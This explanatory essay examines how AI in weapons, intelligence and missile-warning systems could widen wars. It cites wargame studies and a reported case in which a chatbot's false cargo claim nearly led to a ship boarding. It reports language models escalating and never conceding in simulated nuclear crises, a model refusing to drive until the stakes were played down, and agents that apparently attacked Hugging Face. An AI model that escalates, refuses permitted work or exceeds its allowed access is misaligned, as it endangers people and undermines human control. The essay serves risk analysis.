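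Waymo's human assistants normally advise the car rather than steer it. The car sends a question with its camera images, and a person can answer it, mark a lane as closed or suggest a path. The onboard software still does the driving and can reject the suggestion. This suits a slow or unreliable link because the car never needs a person to brake. However, the assistant usually deals only with situations that the software has classified as difficult, so if it misreads a road sign with high confidence, it will not send a question.

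Even when a car requests help, the human operator may give the wrong answer, as happened when a Waymo in Austin sent a query about a school bus's signals. The operator in that case could have kept the car where it was, and had time to look again because the car had stopped.

A stopped self-driving car can usually wait a minute for an operator's answer, though it may block an ambulance, but an armed drone often cannot wait that long. If one operator supervised 43 drones and each found a possible target every ten minutes, the operator would have about 14 seconds per target. Reviewing each target carefully for one minute would take five operators. An army with only one would have to rush the reviews, give up most of the attacks or let the drones strike without human approval.

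## How embedded AI could start or widen a conflict

An operator who has 14 seconds per target will sometimes hit the wrong vehicle. If the vehicle belongs to a country that is not yet fighting, the mistake may bring that country into the war. AI can also play a part when governments widen conflicts on purpose or because they misjudge each other.

Escalation is deliberate when a government knowingly widens a conflict. In February 1917 Germany began sinking merchant ships without warning, although its leaders expected this to bring the United States into the First World War. The United States declared war in April.

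Inadvertent escalation, in which one side misjudges what the other will tolerate, widened the Korean War. In October 1950 American troops crossed into North Korea and advanced towards the Chinese border. China had warned through India's ambassador that it would fight if they did, but American leaders thought it was bluffing. Hundreds of thousands of Chinese soldiers then entered the war.

Accidental escalation can begin with a navigation error. On the night of 24 August 1940, German bombers that were probably lost dropped bombs on central London, which Hitler had placed off limits. Britain bombed Berlin the next night, and within two weeks Germany was bombing London on purpose. Historians disagree about how much the mistake mattered.

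Making a weapon more reliable mainly reduces the risk of accidental escalation. A drone that hits exactly what its operator chose can still widen a war if the target matters more to the enemy than the operator realised.

### The argument in four premises

The argument that embedding AI in weapons and command systems raises the risk of escalation has four premises:

1. Embedded systems act faster than leaders can consult each other.
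2. Armed forces treat false information from a model as fact.
3. A rival cannot tell whether a machine's act was an order or a fault.
4. Fast, automated attacks put pressure on both sides to strike first.

Each premise, if true, would raise the risk by itself, so refuting one does not refute the argument. But even if all four are true, embedding AI could lower the overall risk by removing dangers that human crews create.

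### Faster action

The usual warning about automated escalation comes from finance. On 6 May 2010, trading programs reacting to one another helped drive American share prices down by about 9%, mostly within minutes. A five-second trading pause on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange helped stop the fall, and prices soon recovered most of the loss. In *Army of None*, Scharre calls the military equivalent a "flash war". In such a war, there would be no body like the exchange that could pause both armies.

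A fast exchange of attacks escalates only if the responses get stronger. If each side responds to an attack with one *k* times as strong, the *n*th response is kⁿ times as strong as the first attack. When *k* is 0.8, the twentieth response is about 1% as strong as the first attack. When *k* is 1.2, it is 38 times as strong. Twenty responses take 3 minutes and 20 seconds at ten seconds each, but nearly three weeks if a cabinet meets once a day to decide on each one.

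Automation therefore gives leaders less time to notice that *k* is above 1. But armed forces largely determine *k* when they decide what their machines may attack. A ship's gun that only shoots down incoming missiles adds almost nothing to the next round, however fast it is, whereas a system that automatically fires back at the launcher can start the spiral that critics fear.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame run by the research organisation RAND. Human players represented the United States, China and other countries in a future Pacific crisis in which both sides had advanced autonomous weapons. The speed of those weapons led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Wong and colleagues also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly signals that a rival wants to de-escalate.

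The players had to imagine how future weapons would behave, and a single game cannot show how likely escalation is. The game is still useful evidence of one way escalation could happen. Players who had allowed their weapons to respond automatically could not easily adjust to what they learned afterwards.

Human crews under time pressure make serious mistakes without AI. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a friendly aircraft appeared on displays where the crew had seen an anti-ship missile, and that somebody then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Because the aircraft was American, the mistake did not widen a conflict. If it had belonged to a neutral country, the same mistake could have caused an international crisis. A faster weapon would have left less time for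 the radio call, though a better classifier might have prevented the mistake.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated through the US military. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed in September that the claim was false and that an analyst had used AI to produce it. The events, as CNN's sources described them, went like this:

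1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii.
2. The chatbot's answer drew on public sources and on secret signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. It wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components.
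3. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, then sent it out.
4. Commanders began preparing to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board it, and military aircraft took off.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the error and called the operation off.

The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. CNN could not determine its cargo, and Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* notes that nobody has made the ship's name or the exact date public.

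The account relies entirely on four unnamed people who spoke to CNN, and other outlets added almost no independent evidence. All four said the military had moved to intercept the ship, but only two said armed personnel were preparing to board and only two said aircraft were in the air, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. Having four sources makes the account more credible than having one, but they may all have heard the story from the same colleagues.

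The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story in the coverage that followed. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) says that neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command answered CNN's questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* mentions another request for comment. Silence about a classified operation is normal, so it is little evidence for or against the story.

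Three senior Democratic senators demanded an investigation in response to the story, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to give their inspectors general (internal watchdogs) unrestricted access. But the senators cited public reports and released no new evidence, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. An inspector general could read the original report and the chatbot's logs, if anyone kept them.

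### How the error travelled

In the Chinese ship case, people gave every order. The chatbot did not control the ships, aircraft or boarding party, and no model was embedded in a weapon. If the boarding had led to fighting, the escalation would still have been accidental, because it would have resulted from an error about the cargo.

The AI error moved up the chain of command in an ordinary-looking report. Military decision-makers are used to trusting the standard report format, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. That trust normally makes sense because the format suggests that an analyst has weighed the sources, but here AI had produced both the conclusion and the format. A commander might have been more suspicious of the same claim in a raw chatbot answer.

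It's unclear who selected the information behind the chatbot's answer. In Schuler's account, the chatbot combined public and secret intelligence, whereas The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst supplied both. If the analyst supplied everything, the answer might have been easy to check against a few documents. If the chatbot searched large databases by itself, the analyst may not have known which documents it had used.

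It is also not known whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to Hindustan Times. Hosted deployment would probably not have prevented the mistake, because military analysts are allowed to ask about a ship's cargo. The developer would have needed the secret intelligence to recognise that the answer was wrong.

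More use creates more chances for such an error, even if each answer is very reliable. More than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel had used GenAI.mil, generating tens of millions of prompts in five months, according to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*. Nobody has said that the analyst used that platform. If a system answered 30 million prompts, and one answer in a million contained a false claim serious enough to prompt an operation, there would be 30 such claims. If analysts caught 90% of them, three would still reach a commander.

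One of CNN's sources said that similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, and some officials said that AI was adding to the pressure on analysts to work faster. The military has no single standard for checking AI-generated information. No standard can meet the senators' goal of keeping AI-generated errors out of every report, and analysts made errors before they had AI. A more practical rule would require every important claim to link to its source document, and someone other than the author to read that document before aircraft take off.

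The senators' letter also cites reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated map data in the Minab strike, which hit a school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports criticism from Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Maven project. He said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that the military had let targeting decline as a career for two decades. If he is right, armed forces are adding faster tools while they have fewer people who can check the results.

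If CNN's account is accurate, the ship incident is good evidence for the second premise, but weak evidence that embedding a model in a weapon caused the problem. Embedding would instead affect whether people have time to catch an error. Officials found this one before anyone boarded, but they would have no time to catch a similar mistake made by a drone in its last 20 seconds of flight.

### Would the boarding have started a war?

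One source said the false report "almost started a war". That is possible, but there isn't enough public information to establish it, and an older case suggests that war was far from certain.

Mistakes by intelligence officers can cause a military confrontation without any AI involved. In 1993 American intelligence claimed that the Chinese cargo ship Yinhe was taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran, and US forces followed it for weeks. China agreed to an inspection in Saudi Arabia, which found no such chemicals. Beijing was furious and demanded an apology, but neither side fired.

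China consented to the Yinhe inspection, which followed weeks of diplomacy. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous, particularly if someone on the ship had resisted. China also has a far stronger navy than in 1993. A boarding would probably not have led to war, but even a small chance of war between two nuclear powers is serious.

The Chinese press reacted calmly once the story came out. Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, quoted Chinese analysts who called for the two countries to cooperate on AI safety. Feng writes for the state-run Global Times, which is often much harsher about the United States. The newspaper would very likely have printed something different if American troops had boarded the ship.

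### Unclear intent

When a crewed aircraft crosses a border, the other side can usually assume that someone gave an order or that the pilot got lost. If a drone crosses, it is also possible that its software failed, that jamming misled its navigation, or that it followed its instructions in a way its commander did not foresee.

In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Poland considered the incursion deliberate. Russia said it had not planned to hit targets in Poland, and Belarus said jamming had sent drones off course. US President Donald Trump said it could have been a mistake. Poland called for consultations with its allies but did not strike back.

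Uncertainty about intent can also help contain a crisis, because it gives a government a reason not to retaliate. How a government interprets an incident depends partly on how often similar incidents happen by accident. Suppose 1,000 drones fly near a border each month and one in 500 strays across. That makes two accidental crossings a month, or 24 a year. If the neighbouring state also sends one drone across deliberately each year, about 96% of crossings are accidents. A government that knows these figures has little reason to treat a single crossing as an attack.

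But an enemy can exploit that calm by hiding real probes among the accidents. A common-cause failure would also look less accidental than one stray drone. If a faulty update sent 50 drones across the border on the same night, the other side would have good reason to think it was a planned attack. The third premise is therefore stronger for fleets that share a model than for single machines.

Logs could help show what happened, but the owner would have to share them with a rival that has good reason to suspect forgery. An onboard model may not have sent its logs before the crash. A hosted model leaves better records, though no government would readily show them to an enemy during a crisis.

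### Pressure to strike first

Suppose a government thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival is about to attack. If it waits and the attack comes, it loses *L*. If it attacks first, it fights a war that costs *F*, whether or not the rival was planning anything. Waiting costs *pL* on average. A government that cares only about its own losses would therefore do better by attacking first when:

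**p > F/L**

If a government would lose 100 units by being hit first and 80 by attacking first, attacking makes sense only if it is more than 80% sure that an attack is coming. If fast autonomous weapons could destroy most of the rival's forces in the first hour, the loss from attacking first, *F*, might fall to 40, and the threshold would fall to 40%. The rival can do the same calculation, which makes each side more afraid of the other and raises *p*, the probability each assigns to being attacked. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

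In June 2025, Ukraine used cheap drones to destroy expensive Russian bombers parked far behind the front. The attack is evidence that surprise can benefit an attacker, so a government may reasonably worry about losing forces before it can use them. But Ukraine and Russia had already been at war for years, so the attack is weak evidence about whether drones would tempt a country at peace to attack.

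AI can also reduce the incentive to attack first. If it improves defences so much that *L* falls to 80 while *F* stays at 80, attacking first never pays. Onboard models may also reduce the temptation to jam first. Jamming can disable a fleet of drones that depends on a radio link, but drones that work without a link are harder to disable this way.

The fourth premise is therefore the least certain. It depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, which may vary by weapon. No known war has started because one side feared the other's autonomous weapons.

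### Why machines might calm a crisis

Losing a machine usually provokes less anger than losing a crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. Trump said he called off a retaliatory strike ten minutes before it was due because it might have killed 150 people, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. If a crew had died, he would have been under much greater pressure to go ahead.

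Erik Lin-Greenberg tested the same idea in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). Players whose side lost a drone retaliated less severely than those whose side lost a crewed aircraft. This is better evidence than the 2019 case alone because the players' situations differed mainly in the type of aircraft.

However, a government may send drones where it would never risk a pilot, and its enemies may be more willing to shoot them down. If losing a drone is a tenth as likely to cause escalation as losing a crewed aircraft, but the government flies 20 times as many missions at the same risk of being shot down, the total risk of escalation from these losses doubles. The lack of a crew also does little to calm a conflict when a drone kills someone, and it won't matter to the relatives of people killed by mistake.

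Better information could prevent some conflicts. In October 1904 Russian warships in the North Sea mistook British fishing boats for Japanese torpedo boats and opened fire, killing fishermen and bringing Britain and Russia close to war. A good image classifier might have identified the trawlers, but it would have helped only if the officers had believed it. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected a correct identification.

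It is therefore reasonable for armed forces to use AI to check a claim that a person already intends to act on. A second system that compared the Chinese ship's manifest with its port records might have found the error earlier. But if it used the same model and faulty data, it might just as easily have confirmed the mistake.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also put language models in charge of fictional countries. In one of the first large studies, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

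In each game, eight copies of one model each ran a country for 14 simulated days. The copies chose from 27 actions, which ranged from sending a message to launching a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. Each game began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. Each model played ten games from each starting point, for a total of 150 games across all models.

All five models escalated, often in ways that were hard to predict, and some built up arms even when the game began peacefully. Nuclear attacks were rare. GPT-4-Base was the most erratic, and its stated reason for one decision to use nuclear weapons was "We have it! Let's use it." These models are now outdated, and GPT-4-Base was never available to ordinary customers.

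A nuclear action added 60 points to a country's escalation score and a de-escalating action deducted 2, so it would take 30 de-escalating actions to offset one nuclear action. This is a sensible way to treat nuclear war, but it means the average score can hide a lot of peaceful behaviour.

In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence*, which used newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) in games between two nuclear-armed countries. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in total. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced what it would do and then chose an action. The action did not have to match the announcement, so the models could bluff. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war, which means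 large-scale strikes on the enemy's homeland.

Nuclear signalling, in which a country threatens or prepares to use nuclear weapons, occurred in 20 of the 21 games, or 95%. Press reports often gave this figure as the share of games in which the models used nuclear weapons. Payne does say that almost all the games also included the use of tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, and that about three-quarters reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Full strategic nuclear war happened in only three games, and in two of those a rule that simulated accidents had made the model's action more severe than the one it chose.

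The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight options that involved yielding, which ranged from a small concession to surrender. This may be more worrying than the 95% figure, because real crises often end when one side gives something up.

For 20 of 21 games, the 95% confidence interval is about 76% to almost 100%. But that calculation assumes the games are independent, and only three models played in them. The games are better described as a detailed study of those models than as a measurement of AI in general.

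### Comparisons with human players

Judging these numbers requires human results, because people might also escalate in a game that offers nuclear weapons and has no real victims. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) directly compared the responses of 214 national security experts, working in teams, with those of OpenAI's models in the same fictional crisis between the United States and China.

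The models and the experts took broadly similar approaches but differed significantly on individual actions. Choices varied between models and also depended on whether a model answered directly or first simulated a discussion between team members. The simulated discussions showed what the paper calls "farcical harmony", with little of the disagreement that real experts produce. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

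Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) examined records of Cold War games with senior American officials and officers, and found that the human players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. This contrasts strikingly with Payne's games, although the scenarios and rules were different.

Members of the public can be much less restrained than experienced officers. In a survey Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, nearly 60% of Americans approved of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city that would kill huge numbers of civilians but save 20,000 American soldiers. A model trained on public text may have absorbed attitudes closer to the public's than to the officers'. The comparison also suggests that people are bolder when the stakes are fictional, since none of those surveyed had to give the order.

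| Study | Who played | Size | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2020 | People using imagined autonomous weapons | One wargame | Machine speed led to inadvertent escalation |
| Rivera and colleagues, 2024 | Five language models | 150 games | All escalated; nuclear attacks were rare |
| Lamparth and colleagues, 2024 | Experts and language models, separately | 214 experts | Broad agreement, but different individual actions |
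| Payne, 2026 | Three newer language models | 21 games | Nuclear signalling in 95% of games |

### What the games can show about systems in service

Critics of these studies point out that small changes to the instructions can change the result. Payne's games support this criticism. GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost in games with no fixed end, but became far more aggressive and won most of its games when it faced a deadline. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter made two simple, non-technical changes to an earlier wargame and greatly reduced the escalation. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature.

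This is a good reason not to quote 95% as a property of AI. It is less reassuring about actual use, because real crises have deadlines and the officers who write prompts usually do not test how their wording affects escalation. A model whose advice changes from patient to aggressive when a prompt mentions a deadline is hard to rely on, even if careful prompting can make the advice less aggressive.

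A model may also treat the game as fiction. Its training text includes many novels and strategy games in which a nuclear crisis has to lead to something dramatic. The way the stakes are described also seems to affect behaviour. In *DrivingBench*, Astra often refused to drive until the researchers played the stakes down. A model might therefore be more cautious about a real war than a simulated one. But a military user could present a real crisis as an exercise, deliberately or not, and receive less cautious advice.

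The most important difference between these studies and military use is the model's role. Rivera's and Payne's models acted as governments with direct control over nuclear weapons, which no state is known to have given a language model. Armed forces use models to summarise intelligence, rank targets and draft plans. An aggressive model could still influence a decision by leaving concessions off a list of options, and busy officers may rely too heavily on its recommendations. But a human leader would have to accept the advice, and a staff officer might add the missing option.

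The games are most useful for identifying behaviour that a buyer should test for. Payne's results are a good reason for an armed force to check whether its own model ever recommends a concession, using the prompts and data its officers will use. It could repeat the test after each update.

A more useful experiment would randomly assign officers to teams with or without a model, give every team the same crisis and compare their decisions. It should include cases where the intelligence is false, as it was for the Chinese ship, and count how many teams open the original manifest before sending a boarding party.

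## Satellites, missile warning and nuclear forces

Officials could call off the boarding of the Chinese ship because they had time to reread the intelligence. Leaders who receive a warning of nuclear attack have much less time. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine offshore may take 10 to 15 minutes. A missile fired between India and Pakistan, which fought for several days in May 2025, could arrive in under 10 minutes.

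### From heat to a decision

A long-range missile's engines burn for about three to five minutes and give off intense infrared light. American warning satellites, many of them 36,000 km above the equator, can detect this light within about a minute of launch. Computers on the ground compare the missile's brightness and movement with those of known missiles and estimate where it is heading. Once the engines stop, these satellites usually lose track of the missile.

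Ground radars detect a missile later than satellites do because the Earth's curve hides it at first. A warhead 1,000 km up rises above a radar's horizon when it is about 3,400 km away. If it covers 10,000 km in 30 minutes, it is then ten minutes from the radar. The United States gains time by keeping radars in Greenland, Britain and Alaska, close to the likely flight paths.

Officers at a warning centre compare the satellite and radar reports, check that the sensors are working and judge whether an attack is under way. In the United States, their assessment goes to the president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons and may have less than ten minutes to decide.

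Software has filtered warning data for decades, but there is no public evidence that a language model judges whether an attack is real. AI is entering the work around that judgement, including intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*. The Pentagon also plans to link the sensors and weapons of all its services and use AI to organise the incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* reports that one part of that plan covers nuclear command.

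The best argument for using AI in missile warning is that recognising a faint missile a minute sooner gives the president another minute to think. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear risks, worries that faster systems could also leave people so little time that they must rely on AI to keep up.

### The false alarm of 26 September 1983

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet Union's Oko satellite system mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for the heat of missile engines and reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, broke protocol and refused to report a confirmed attack, because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. Arab News reports that thirty years later Petrov said his superiors "were lucky it was me on shift that night."

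No one can know whether Petrov prevented a mistaken nuclear strike, though Arab News also credits him with doing so. He did not control any missiles, and his superiors could have waited for the ground radars, which would have found nothing. But the alarm came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, when Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack. A report of five confirmed missiles could have done a lot of damage before the radars showed it was false.

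Petrov relied on how he expected the United States to begin a nuclear war, which the satellite could not measure. A model trained only to recognise missile engines could not have reasoned this way, though one with wider information might have.

His argument would be less safe today. A senior Pentagon official, Elbridge Colby, has said that the United States will focus on "rationally employable, limited options", according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). If nuclear powers plan small strikes, an officer has less reason to assume that an alarm showing only five missiles is false.

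### Why an alarm is probably false

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is one in a million. A detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over a million days, there would be about one attack, which the detector would almost certainly catch, and about 100 false alarms. The chance that an alarm means a real attack is therefore:

(0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ **1%**

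A better classifier helps, but if AI made false alarms ten times rarer, an alarm would still mean a real attack only 9% of the time. That improvement would also be hard to demonstrate. By the rule of three, the operator would need about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm to show that the rate was below one day in 10,000. Engineers can test the system much faster by replaying old sensor data, but that data may not include the kind of unusual cloud that causes the next false alarm.

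A second sensor helps far more if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose it is as accurate as the first and leaders respond only when both raise an alarm. Both would give a false alarm on the same day about once in 100 million days, so a double alarm would mean a real attack 99% of the time. However, the pair would catch about 98% of attacks, compared with 99% for a single sensor.

That gain shrinks quickly if the second sensor tends to repeat the first one's mistakes.

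| Share of the first sensor's false alarms that the second repeats | Chance that a double alarm means a real attack |
|---|---|
| 0.01% (independent errors) | 99% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 100% | 1% |

Satellites and radars can check each other's missile warnings because they measure different things. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a hot engine to a satellite, but it produces no radar echo. If one model interprets both sensors, the two warnings become much less independent. Nobody has recorded a real nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train the model largely on test launches and simulations, and any mistake in the simulations could affect how it interprets both sensors. A model that has already received a satellite alarm may also be more likely to classify an unclear radar echo as a warhead. Two copies of a model also share errors, as do many models from different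 companies.

In November 1979, data from a training exercise entered the live computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian warning command, and the screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly and learned that none had detected a missile. This check worked because the sites' own readings had not passed through the faulty computers.

Operators can also mistake a harmless rocket for an attack when two independent sensors correctly detect it. In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a research rocket launched from Norway. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice had not reached them, and officers activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. An infrared satellite could have confirmed the launch without showing that the rocket was harmless.

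The meaning of an alarm depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. If leaders in a crisis put the chance of attack at one in 1,000 per day instead of one in a million, a single alarm from the same detector implies a 91% chance that an attack is under way. Nobody knows the true daily chance, so a system that displays "91%" would present a guess about the rival's intentions as if it were a measurement.

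### Satellites that serve nuclear and ordinary forces

The American satellites that would detect a nuclear attack also detect conventional missiles, such as those Iran fires. Some communications satellites carry both nuclear orders and everyday military traffic. An enemy in a conventional war therefore has good reason to jam or blind these satellites, perhaps only to get its own conventional missiles past American defences. But Washington could mistake the loss of its warning satellites for the start of a nuclear strike. This inadvertent escalation would be serious because a 2018 US policy review listed attacks on warning and command systems among those that might justify a nuclear response.

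Cyberattacks create the same danger and are harder to trace. US and Chinese experts quoted in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) say that an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing with minutes to judge whether the other government had attacked. OpenAI took nine days to find out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and a government accused of attacking a command network might need as long to answer accurately.

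Spreading the work over many satellites makes the loss of one less alarming. Dinner (2026), in *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion*, reports that the US ordered 36 more missile-tracking satellites in July 2026 for up to $1.75 billion, or about $49 million each. SpaceX is also building a military data network in low orbit. UA.News' *US Space Force awards Viasat up to $450m Golden Dome contract* describes a control centre that will automatically reroute data when an enemy jams a link or traffic overloads it. Commercial satellites are due to join later.

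This makes the network harder to disable and so less tempting to attack, but an enemy is also less able to tell what it is attacking. If software can move missile-warning data onto a commercial satellite within seconds, an enemy that jams the satellite to cut off a drone may unintentionally interrupt missile warning.

### Manoeuvres that look hostile

A satellite that approaches another may be inspecting it, avoiding debris or preparing to attack, and its early movements can look the same in each case. In January 2020 a Russian satellite matched its orbit to that of an American spy satellite and stayed near it. The head of the US Space Force called this unusual and disturbing, while Russia described its satellite as an inspector.

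Satellites that avoid collisions automatically make more harmless manoeuvres that are hard to predict. China complained to the United Nations in December 2021 that its crewed space station had twice moved that year to avoid Starlink satellites. It said that one of the satellites had kept manoeuvring in a way its controllers could not predict. The United States replied that it had not calculated a significant risk of collision. The two governments may have disagreed partly because only SpaceX knew what its satellites would do next.

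Starlink satellites were making about 290,000 avoidance manoeuvres a year in early 2025. If one in 100,000 looked like an approach to a military satellite, there would be about three such cases a year. Most suspicious approaches would then be accidental, but an attacker could pass off a deliberate approach as one of them, as with drones that stray across a border.

When a satellite approaches another in orbit, operators often have time to ask its owner what it is doing, unlike in missile warning. A satellite 50 km away that closes at 10 metres per second takes 83 minutes to arrive. If operators published their planned manoeuvres, a rival could check whether an approaching satellite was following its plan. Automated systems could publish these plans themselves, though armed forces rarely want to reveal where their satellites are going.

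### Golden Dome and the boost phase

Golden Dome, the missile defence programme that President Trump announced in January 2025, would put interceptors in orbit. They would try to hit a missile during its boost phase, while its engines are burning. At that stage the missile is bright, relatively slow and not yet able to release its warheads and decoys, but the boost phase of a modern solid-fuel missile lasts only about three minutes.

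If a missile's engines burn for 180 seconds and the system needs 50 seconds to detect the missile and calculate its course, an interceptor has 130 seconds to reach it. For an interceptor that averages 4 km per second, every second a person spends deciding shortens its reach by 4 km. Interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth, so most are too far away at any moment, and a shorter reach means the system needs more of them.

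| Time for human approval | Interceptor's reach | Interceptors needed to keep one within reach, on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 520 km | about 600 |
| 10 seconds | 480 km | about 700 |
| 30 seconds | 400 km | about 1,000 |
| 60 seconds | 280 km | about 2,100 |

These rough figures assume that the interceptors are spread evenly over the Earth and reach full speed instantly. They also cover only one missile, and ten launched together from one place would require about ten times as many interceptors. On these figures, giving a person one minute to approve each shot would more than triple the size of the system.

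The cost gives designers a strong reason to let people approve interceptions in advance. A commander could switch on an automatic mode during a crisis, as a ship's captain does with the Phalanx gun, and limit it to launches from certain places. But nobody would check each rocket before the interceptor hit it. There were about 260 orbital launch attempts in 2024. If the system were always on and mistook one such launch in 1,000 for an attack, it would fire at a harmless rocket about every four years, possibly one with a crew.

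Known launch sites and advance notices would make such a mistake rarer. Supporters can argue that a mistaken interception is far less terrible than a mistaken nuclear launch, and that a leader with a working shield has less reason to retaliate before the facts are clear. Russia and China worry that the United States might be more willing to strike first if the shield could stop a weakened retaliation. In response, they might build more missiles or plan to fire sooner. An interceptor that can hit a rising missile may also be able to hit a satellite, so its movements in orbit would cause suspicion.

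Golden Dome's orbital interceptors do not yet exist as a working system. The Space Force has chosen companies to build prototypes and plans flight demonstrations in 2027 (Jamison, 2026, *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*). Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Pentagon has since removed several of these companies, including SpaceX, from parts of the competition because they did not pass the first stage, which tested components such as basic software and engines (Interfax-Ukraine, *Пентагон виключив SpaceX із проєкту розробки супутників-перехоплювачів системи ПРО "Золотий купол"*). The companies were competing for $3.2 billion in prototype funding. The Congressional Budget Office expects the full interceptor network to cost more than $700 billion.

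### Promises to keep people in control

The United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A later government can replace such a review. Congress went further in December 2024 and made it US policy, by law, that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decision. This principle requires a person to act before a launch, so a system that launched unless a person stopped it would violate it.

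On 16 November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was useful but narrow, since a person would still have made the decision if an officer ordered a launch because a model had wrongly reported an attack. France and Britain have declared a broader policy of human control, which covers actions critical to "informing" a decision as well as executing it.

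The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) is broader still because it demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole. It also urges nuclear powers to publish policies on how they ensure this. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but such resolutions do not bind states. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, no nuclear-weapon state voted for it.

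The United States, Russia, France and Britain voted against the resolution, although three of the four had already made similar commitments for their own forces. They may have objected to the demand for oversight of the whole system, since software already filters warning data, or to the text's repeated calls for nuclear disarmament. The United States also objects to the UN as a forum for the issue. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that American delegates saw a related resolution on military AI as a step towards centralised global control. That resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations.

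In October 2026, India told a UN committee that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). That month, the United States maintained that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

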